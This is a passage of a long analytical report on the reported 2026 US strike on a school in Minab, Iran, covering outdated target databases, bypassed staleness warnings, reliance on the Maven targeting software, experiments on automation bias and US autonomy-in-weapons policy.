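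Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead. Iranian authorities gave The New York Times a death toll of at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva told Reuters (2026) that 150 students had died. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a US official's figure of at least 165 civilians.

Outside groups count slightly fewer. Airwars lists at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports nearly 200 dead, but also estimates that 120 were children. The number of children is therefore less certain than the total. Even the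 lowest count is several times the number of civilians killed in Uruzgan or Kabul.

### A fence, a separate entrance and a note from 2019

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as part of the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New Indian Express reported that a playground and sports markings had appeared years before the attack. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

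The analysts in Uruzgan had to judge people who were a few pixels tall. At Minab the images were clear enough to show a fence, a separate gate and a playground, but someone still had to compare new images with old ones. The fence alone could have been an internal boundary on a base, but all three features together were good reason to ask who was using the building. The school also had a website and an entry in Iranian business listings.

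In 2019, an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran saw that the site had changed and entered remarks about it in a digital intelligence tool, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for an article in the Los Angeles Times. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the target database.

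Nobody has published the note, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analyst wrote "school", "possible school" or only that the site looked different. Vaguer wording would have given a later reader less reason to act. But the analyst's tool could not transfer even a definite statement to the target database.

The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), was created by the Pentagon in the 1980s and often depends on people typing in information. At least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to it, so an analyst who doubted a target's label had to get the remark copied into MIDB by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS),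 is years behind schedule, and US forces now use both.

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine still describes MIDB as the authoritative national database. MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists of places US forces should not attack, so officials could not properly update either without the information the analyst had put elsewhere. A reviewer who checked the Minab site against the no-strike list would have been using the same database that listed the site as a military base.

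A screener's chat message is useful for minutes, and its author is usually still on duty to answer questions. The Minab note had to remain useful for seven years to people who may never have met its author, so it had to be attached to the record they would open.

### Warnings that the records were old

In July 2026, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had also carried warnings that some records on Iran were out of date and needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. A White House official neither confirmed nor denied the report and said the United States does not target civilians.

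Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had not managed to update every record, so they began with mobile targets and those that posed the greatest threat. That order made sense if they were worried about location, since a missile launcher, unlike a building, can move overnight. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct, as when part of a base becomes a school.

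A computer can generate a warning about a record's age from the date alone. Because the warning does not depend on anyone's opinion of the target, it can appear even when every analyst is confident, but it also appears on old records that are still correct. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, commanders had no particular reason to pick out Minab. The analyst's note would have given them a reason, and they would have known from the warning that nobody had properly checked the site since.

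The New Indian Express, retelling a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war and planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. US forces then reportedly struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. By contrast, when relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old target records there, and the most important ones took them more than a year.

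There was therefore no time for a full update, but there may have been time for a brief check of each site. If 20 teams had worked 12 hours a day for three days, for example, they would have had 720 hours for 1,000 targets, or about 43 minutes each. That is enough to compare an old satellite image with a recent one, if the recent one is already available, and to search for the site on a public map. Commanders could also have postponed strikes on the fixed targets that nobody had time to check. The school would probably have been easier to recognise than most mistakes on the list, because it had a playground and a website.

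The Pentagon already had a procedure for this kind of check, called target vetting, in which officials assess the intelligence behind a target and look at any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. Doctrine makes it optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command did vet targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it started this formal process. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the military had neglected targeting as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

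Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch argued in March that the US military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. She said the early findings showed that it had broken the laws of war, and she refused to call the strike "a blameless mistake". CNN's later report, if correct, strengthens her argument. A commander can reasonably rely on a record that looks sound, but relying on one that carries a warning to check it again is much harder to defend. Whether anyone acted recklessly, which could make the attack a war crime, would depend on what each commander saw and how specific that information was.

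### What five reviews are worth

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that the site would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. It had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers can examine. Human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The New Indian Express reports that the people involved included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and plan how to attack them), legal advisers and commanders, and that confidence in the military label remained high throughout.

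Several reviews are much better than one only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer catches half of all wrongly labelled targets. If five reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss a particular error is about 3 per cent. If they all trust the same record, they may all miss the same errors, in which case five reviewers would miss half of the errors, just as one would.

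Most real reviews fall somewhere in between. Let *m* be the chance that one reviewer misses an error, *n* the number of reviewers, and *c* the share of errors for which they all depend on the same evidence and so give the same answer. Then:

share of errors missed = c × m + (1 − c) × mⁿ

The table applies this to an invented list of 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrongly labelled, with five reviewers who each catch half of the errors.

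| Share of errors for which reviewers depend on the same evidence | Errors missed | Wrong targets left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | Fewer than 1 |
| A quarter | 15% | 3 |
| Half | 27% | 5 |
| All | 50% | 10 |

Adding reviewers helps little when they share much of their evidence. In the third row, going from five reviewers to ten lowers the share of missed errors only from 26.6 to 25 per cent. If all five reviewers use the same record, adding one who works from a new picture and also catches half of the errors cuts the share from 50 to 25 per cent.

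Dependent reviews can also make a commander too confident. If reviewers never reject a correct target, a target on this list that has passed five independent reviews has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being wrong, compared with about 1 in 100 if all five reviews relied on the same record. A commander who wrongly assumes the five approvals are independent will therefore underestimate the chance of error by a factor of about sixteen.

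Even a 50 per cent success rate may be too high for Minab. If the target file contained no trace of the school, someone who read only the file could not have found it. A lawyer whose file describes an IRGC naval facility can easily answer the legal question, but the answer is useless if the description is wrong. The imagery specialists had the best chance of noticing the mistake because they could look at the site itself.

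According to The New York Times, targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. That would date the images to about 2019, three years after the fence and separate entrance had become visible. Old images can explain why reviewers did not see children playing in December 2025, but they do not fully explain why reviewers missed the fence. Any who looked at the images may have seen the fence and assumed it was part of the base because of how the site was already labeled.

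### The team of ten

Another group of reviewers, the civilian-harm team, might have worked from different evidence. Such teams help commanders make sure targets are military, add schools and religious sites to no-strike lists, and advise on how many civilians are nearby, according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Central Command's team reportedly shrank from ten people to one as part of wider cuts under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Bloomberg's sources said no one on the team reviewed the Minab site.

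Central Command's spokesman, Capt. Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person had been assigned to the work, according to the Daily Herald, but gave no other number. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a few of the posts. The denial and the reported cut could therefore both be accurate, but for different dates.

It is uncertain whether the full team would have saved the school. Ten people would have had a few days to review 1,000 targets, or 100 each, and would have had to choose which sites to examine. They would also have started with poor records. Wes Bryant, who headed the Pentagon's branch for assessing civilian harm, said officials knew the no-strike list was out of date even before the cuts. His office had been discussing an update, but he said work on it stopped under Hegseth. A completed update might have done more than a last-minute review,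 because it could have corrected the record before anyone was in a hurry.

### Human error or too much trust in Maven

In the earliest detailed account of the cause, published in March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. They said the analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can search far more material than a team of analysts. He also wrote that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and Minab was a known, fixed target.

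The Decoder gives the software a larger role, saying that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more limited use, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents, though he agrees that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. These accounts may be partly compatible. If Minab was already on the list, Maven did not have to find it, but a high ranking could still have put it among the first day's targets.

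Bloomberg's investigation in September made a different criticism. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to later Bloomberg reporting carried by The Straits Times. Some military personnel had expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated information about a target. This is a form of automation bias, in which the staff assumed the software had carried out a check and took the absence of a warning as a good sign, rather than simply accepting an answer it had given them.

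Albergotti's description of normal practice makes that assumption look especially dangerous. He writes that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would have sent the site for further examination by computer vision, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software's closest check came after a person had become suspicious, so if some reviewers were waiting for the software to flag a problem first, that check was unlikely to happen. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

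Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The company says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence against Maven in this case. It has a point about the data. Government analysts created the wrong label long before the strike, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, supplied the outdated information that Central Command used to set the coordinates. But Maven could still have made that mistake easier to act on, because a system that ranks targets in minutes leaves less time for someone to look at a new picture.

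According to The New Indian Express, Palantir later developed functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and search for information that could rule it out. This suggests that such a check was technically possible and that Maven did not previously perform it in the same way. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often add features after accidents they did not cause. The check's value will depend on its sources. Software that reads only MIDB would only recheck the same record. A comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts told Bloomberg they would like to see, could have found the school.

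The published evidence fits a combination of these explanations better than any one of them. People mislabeled the school, failed to correct the label and reportedly bypassed warnings about how old it was. Maven probably helped them process the target quickly, and some of them trusted it to catch errors it did not check for. None of the accounts shows that software chose the school without human approval. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans made the final decision on what to attack, which may be true, but they did not know what the building was.

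### The unreleased investigation

Cooper ordered the formal investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has been reviewing it since. A US official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

Cohen reports that Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence after a notable strike, but that by early July nobody had ordered them to do so for Minab. Three sources criticised the omission, and one said the review could have taken place at the same time as the outside investigation. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the review, and that the investigators should have no ties to any agency involved in the strike. The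 reply has some merit, because the agency would have been examining its own data. But the sources also said that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators learned from interviews. Other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used that information to avoid a similar mistake.

Nearly everything known about the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on Maven comes from unnamed people. The report could show what the analyst wrote in 2019, how many records carried warnings, whether Central Command began formal vetting and what its staff thought Maven would check. Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report", though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

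By mid-October, officials said the investigation had been all but complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and members of Congress were working on bills to force disclosure. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026) cited The Atlantic as saying that the Pentagon had still given no official cause for the strike. There was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report by 4 December.

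## Experiments on people who must judge unclear images with a machine's advice

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike had reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated information. Investigators can rarely measure how much such trust affects a decision, because nobody knows what the staff would have concluded without the software. Researchers can measure it in an experiment by recording a person's first judgement of an image, giving advice they know to be right or wrong, and seeing whether the judgement changes.

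The results differ sharply between experiments. American students and internet users often deferred to a machine whose advice was random. Trainee officers in Australia and the United States mostly kept to their own view, and Israeli military personnel trusted human intelligence officers more than software.

### A drone game with random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, describe two experiments, the first with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and the second with 423 adults in the United States, online. Each participant played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike leaves. They also told them that enemies who escaped would go on to kill civilians, so never firing was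 not a safe choice.

At each place, the game went as follows:

1. Eight grey aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), which meant civilians.
2. One of the pictures came back without its symbol. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, with no time limit, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
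3. A robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decision was the participant's. The researchers had programmed it to disagree half the time, whatever the right answer was.
4. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating. After one more comment from the robot, they fired a missile or withdrew.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. When it agreed, they kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time. In the cases where the robot had disagreed, participants' final decision to fire or withdraw went against their first judgement 61.9 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second.

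People mostly switched to the robot's answer when they were unsure. Those who kept their own answer had started with an average confidence of about 66, compared with about 49 for those who switched. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although nobody had told them how either was doing.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than the same figure on a screen. In the online experiment, participants gave way 65.1 per cent of the time to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for the humanoid. A label on a video screen might therefore be similarly persuasive.

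The robot's agreement also had a less visible effect, raising participants' confidence by about 16 points. Those who kept their answers when it disagreed lost only 8 or 9 points. Its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right, and roughly three in ten first answers were wrong, so some participants became more confident in a mistake because the robot happened to agree.

### From 70 per cent right to 50

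UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the press release about the experiments, reports that participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final choices about 50 per cent. Those figures do not follow from the reversal rate. Let *a* be the accuracy of a person's first answers, *q* the accuracy of the adviser, and *s* the share of disagreements in which the person switches. If people switch equally often whether they are right or wrong, then:

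final accuracy = a + s(q − a)

With *a* at 70 per cent, *q* at 50 per cent and *s* at two-thirds, final accuracy is 57 per cent.

The gap arises because Holbrook and colleagues report the falls in accuracy only for trials in which the robot disagreed. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. In the other trials almost nobody changed an answer, so accuracy hardly moved. Averaging the two halves gives about 63 per cent for the first experiment and 53 per cent for the second. The press release also says that two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper counts decisions, not people.

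The students switched somewhat more often when their first answer was wrong, so their accuracy in the disagreement trials was 53.8 per cent rather than the 46 per cent that indiscriminate switching would have produced. The paper reports the same tendency online, but its figures don't fit, because indiscriminate switching would have left the online group at 45 per cent, above the reported 41.3. The figures would fit only if the online group's first answers were right in more than three-quarters of the disagreement trials, compared with 65 per cent overall. The size of the online group's fall in accuracy is therefore less certain than the reversal rate.

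A robot that guesses is a hard test of human judgement, because the more people defer to it, the less accurate they are. Nobody would buy such a machine for targeting. The table applies the formula to a person who is right 70 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy of the machine | Person follows it in a third of disagreements | In two-thirds | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 63% | 60% |
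| 90% | 77% | 83% | 90% |

Switching to the machine's answer ruined scores in Holbrook's game, but it would improve them if the machine were right nine times in ten. Switching helps on average when the machine is better than the person and hurts when it is worse, so a reversal rate alone cannot show that people trust a machine too much. The Pentagon's figures put accuracy at 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for analysts. If both figures measure the same thing, analysts who followed the software in two-thirds of disagreements would fall to 68 per cent.

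### Trainee officers and labelled video

The Australian experiment came closer to an analyst's work because participants watched video with labels on it. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from all three services at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner using a camera and a remotely controlled gun to protect colleagues at a checkpoint 500 metres away. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the orders allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

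In one set of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added text labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that labels objects on a screen. Each clip had a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Each participant saw 12 of the 24 versions, and each clip lasted about 20 seconds.

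The labels had no measurable effect on the decisions of the first 54 participants. The researchers thought the video might be too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no statistically significant difference. In one breakdown of the blurred clips, participants did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with right ones (69.4 per cent) or none (66.7 per cent).

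The object the person carried mattered far more. For someone in military clothing with a wrong label on the screen, the researchers' statistical model estimates that participants watching the clear video decided correctly 94 per cent of the time if the object was a rifle and 32 per cent if it was the camera, which had an unusual shape. For the blurred video, the estimates are 87 and 20 per cent. Participants shot most of the people holding the camera, and there is no sign that a correct label stopped them.

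Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants tended to hesitate before firing. They base this on clear-video accuracy of 96.1 per cent when the right choice was to hold fire and 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. But each choice was right for half the clips, so the two figures should average close to the overall accuracy of 77.6 per cent, and they average 82.5. The figures are consistent with the overall accuracy if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were. On that reading, participants fired too often, which also agrees with the results for the camera.

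The study is too small to prove that labels never matter. With only 27 people in the blurred round, it could have missed an effect large enough to raise correct decisions from 70 to about 80 per cent. More participants in that round said that the labels had influenced them, for better or worse. The cautious lesson in an article for the Australian Army Research Centre is that researchers should not assume that people give a machine's output any weight.

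Both the Australians and Holbrook's participants worked with a machine that was wrong half the time, but only the Australians could notice its mistakes. They had the object in front of them, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. In Holbrook's game, the picture on the screen no longer gave any clue to the answer, and nobody found out who had been right. This difference and the Australians' training probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

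Although the Australians ignored the machine, most felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one.

### Aircraft, cadets and the public

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, in 2022. Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten pictures in which some of these features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then suggested an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, but made its answers right or wrong at random in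 both cases.

A later paper, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), reports that reliance on the machine followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Very few participants knew more than a little about AI, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about it correctly.

For the 2026 paper, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed a right answer to match wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a model to estimate rates of about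 8 and 18 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and classes on AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept help. The difference remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores, but it could still reflect the kind of person West Point admits, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

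The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which gave them 516 trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets had five easier trials each, 44 per cent of them with an AI adviser, which makes 519 AI-advised trials, including those in which the AI agreed. The public's count matches its total in the same way. If the counts include trials in which the AI agreed, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

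People sometimes reject correct advice from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on its own mistaken judgement instead.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

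*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, is the study closest to real targeting work. They built a close copy of a targeting system in military use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study, but also criticizes legal scholars for often assuming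 automation bias in targeting without testing for it.

This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It is hard to reconcile with the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong. The evidence and the report could both be right. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Participants also had no list of thousands of names to get through and no commander waiting for targets.

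Approval rates measure which source people prefer, not how well they spot errors. A reviewer may distrust software in general and still miss the one target in fifty that is a school. Distrust of software also doesn't protect civilians from a human officer's mistake, and in this experiment people approved human officers' targets more easily. Another reader, summarising the paper on the blog, noted that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is right, the number of strikes depends on who reviews the targets as well as on who or what proposes them.

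### What the remedies have achieved

One popular remedy is to make people judge an image before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did this every time and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. Judging first may have helped a little, but neither this experiment nor the aircraft test can show whether it did, because neither had a group that saw the machine's answer first. Recording the first answer is also useful because it shows afterwards that an analyst had a doubt and dropped it when the label appeared.

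Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring a period of thought before the advice appears or showing it only to people who ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI. The task was planning healthy meals, so nobody knows how much of the effect would carry over to a strike cell. Warning people that the machine can be wrong looks less effective, since Holbrook's robot did so before it started and people still relied on it too much.

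Telling people how reliable a machine is can help them judge its advice, but only if the information is true. In the aircraft test, cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when they believed that the adviser had passed extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the two kinds of adviser were equally unreliable, so the descriptions had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A badly calibrated confidence score beside a label could mislead analysts in the same way.

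Explanations carry a similar risk, because detail can make both right and wrong recommendations more convincing. In the Israeli study, extra detail removed the preference for human officers and, according to the abstract, also led to more thoughtful evaluation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

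The problem remains even with better software. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People have less reason to check a machine that is nearly always right, so they are more likely to miss its rare mistakes. The Australians, by contrast, saw the labels fail early and often.

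None of these remedies deals with omission errors like the one reported at Minab, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues say their experiment could not measure such errors. Holbrook's could not either, because the robot always gave advice. To test for them, researchers would have to give people a generally reliable alarm, let it miss something visible in the picture, and see who noticed.

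### What carries over to real crews

The table shows how far three of the experiments were from an analyst's working conditions.

| | Participants | Evidence they could still examine | Time to decide | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and internet users | None, only their memory | No limit | Right half the time |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Trainee officers | The person and object on the video | About 20 seconds | Labels right as often as wrong |
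| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young members of the public | A picture with some features hidden | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | Right or wrong at random |

A screener watching labelled drone video is much like the Australian trainees, while an officer looking at a dot on Maven's map is closer to Holbrook's participants. The experiments therefore suggest that analysts will resist a wrong label more often if they can still see the original image.

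Real crews also have far more training and can often keep watching or ask for another sensor, but they get tired. The Australian clips were short enough to avoid fatigue, and some participants complained that 20 seconds felt slow. In all three experiments, enemies were about as common as harmless people or friendly aircraft. When real threats are rare, an analyst who gets used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real threat.

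No experiment can reproduce the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone. Holbrook's participants seem to have taken the game seriously, because they were more reluctant to give up a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to kill better than bad advice to hold fire. This is encouraging for software that looks for civilians, since a crew may accept its advice more readily than advice from software that proposes targets. But the game was untimed, and the participants were not trying to protect soldiers on the ground, whereas the crew over Uruzgan believed it was doing so.

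These experiments differ most from real strikes in that each participant decided alone. In a real strike, an analyst who disagrees with a label may have to persuade a crew, an air controller and a commander who have all seen it, and each of them may have grown more confident because the software agreed with them. An organisation can also order its staff to accept a machine's output, in which case the individual's bias hardly matters. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing such orders in laboratory experiments with teams. Those experiments could also test whether a commander sides with a junior analyst who is right or a machine that is wrong.

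## Rules and proposals that would give an analyst's doubt more force

An armed force can order its staff to accept software's recommendations, or to stop and listen when an analyst hesitates. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons requires neither. It was written for weapons that can pick their own targets and has little bearing on software that suggests targets to a person.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

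The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let the people who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when to apply force.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association noted the same omission. A flexible word has some merit, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets needs less human deliberation than a missile aimed at a house. The phrase is also a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. But the directive sets no minimum that an analyst could cite when they think a commander has looked at a target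 too briefly.

The directive's definitions determine how strictly it applies. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. With a few exceptions, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before US forces receive it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected and does not need this senior review. Its software may still find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones selected.

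The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon could plausibly treat Maven, which does not fire anything, as exempt. If Maven counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would have to meet the directive's general standards but would not need the senior review. Either way, one officer's approval of each target keeps the software out of the strictest category, even if the officer spends 20 seconds on each approval.

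For the weapons it covers, the directive requires realistic testing, training in the system's limits, and data sources that staff can audit. These requirements can help an operator form a doubt, but the directive has no rule on how that doubt should reach the commander or whether anyone must answer it. The wider law has no such rule either. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in reaching them.

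The directive may matter more if the Pentagon moves to the arrangement anticipated in its April 2026 doctrine, in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own counts as autonomous under the directive, even if an operator can override it.

Officials and lawmakers wanted to change the directive in 2026, for different reasons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples, mine-hunting machines and space-based interceptors, have little to do with an analyst's doubt. The House defence bill would extend the directive to software used for planning operations, developing targets or recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute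 called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, but that it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision.

### The civilian-harm plan and the cuts

After the Kabul strike, CIVIC (2021) called for a formal Pentagon instruction on civilian harm. The Pentagon has since adopted a 2022 action plan and Instruction 3000.17. Human Rights Watch says US forces improved in the years before the Iran war by using more than one source of intelligence, having teams advise on the civilians around a target, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike.

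A team that studies the civilian surroundings is meant to notice reasons for doubt that a busy strike cell might miss. After the Kabul strike, Lt. Gen. Said recommended a red team, whose job is to state such doubts. Both teams need staff and a commander who will listen.

According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the policies formally remain in force, but their resources have shrunk drastically since early 2025. The reported cut to Central Command's team was part of that reduction. The administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Congress would first have to repeal a legal requirement. A safeguard written into law is harder to remove than one that depends on a department's staffing.

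Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has spoken openly about the thinking behind the cuts. He favours "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. More narrowly, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. The action plan's drafters claimed it would work in both kinds of war.

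Deptula is right that no force could watch every target for eight hours in such a war. But Minab was also part of a large, fast campaign, and avoiding the mistake there required a recent picture and a search of public information, not hours of drone video. Central Command has not abandoned the subject of reducing civilian harm, and the Straits Times reports that it held a symposium on it in October 2026.

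### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

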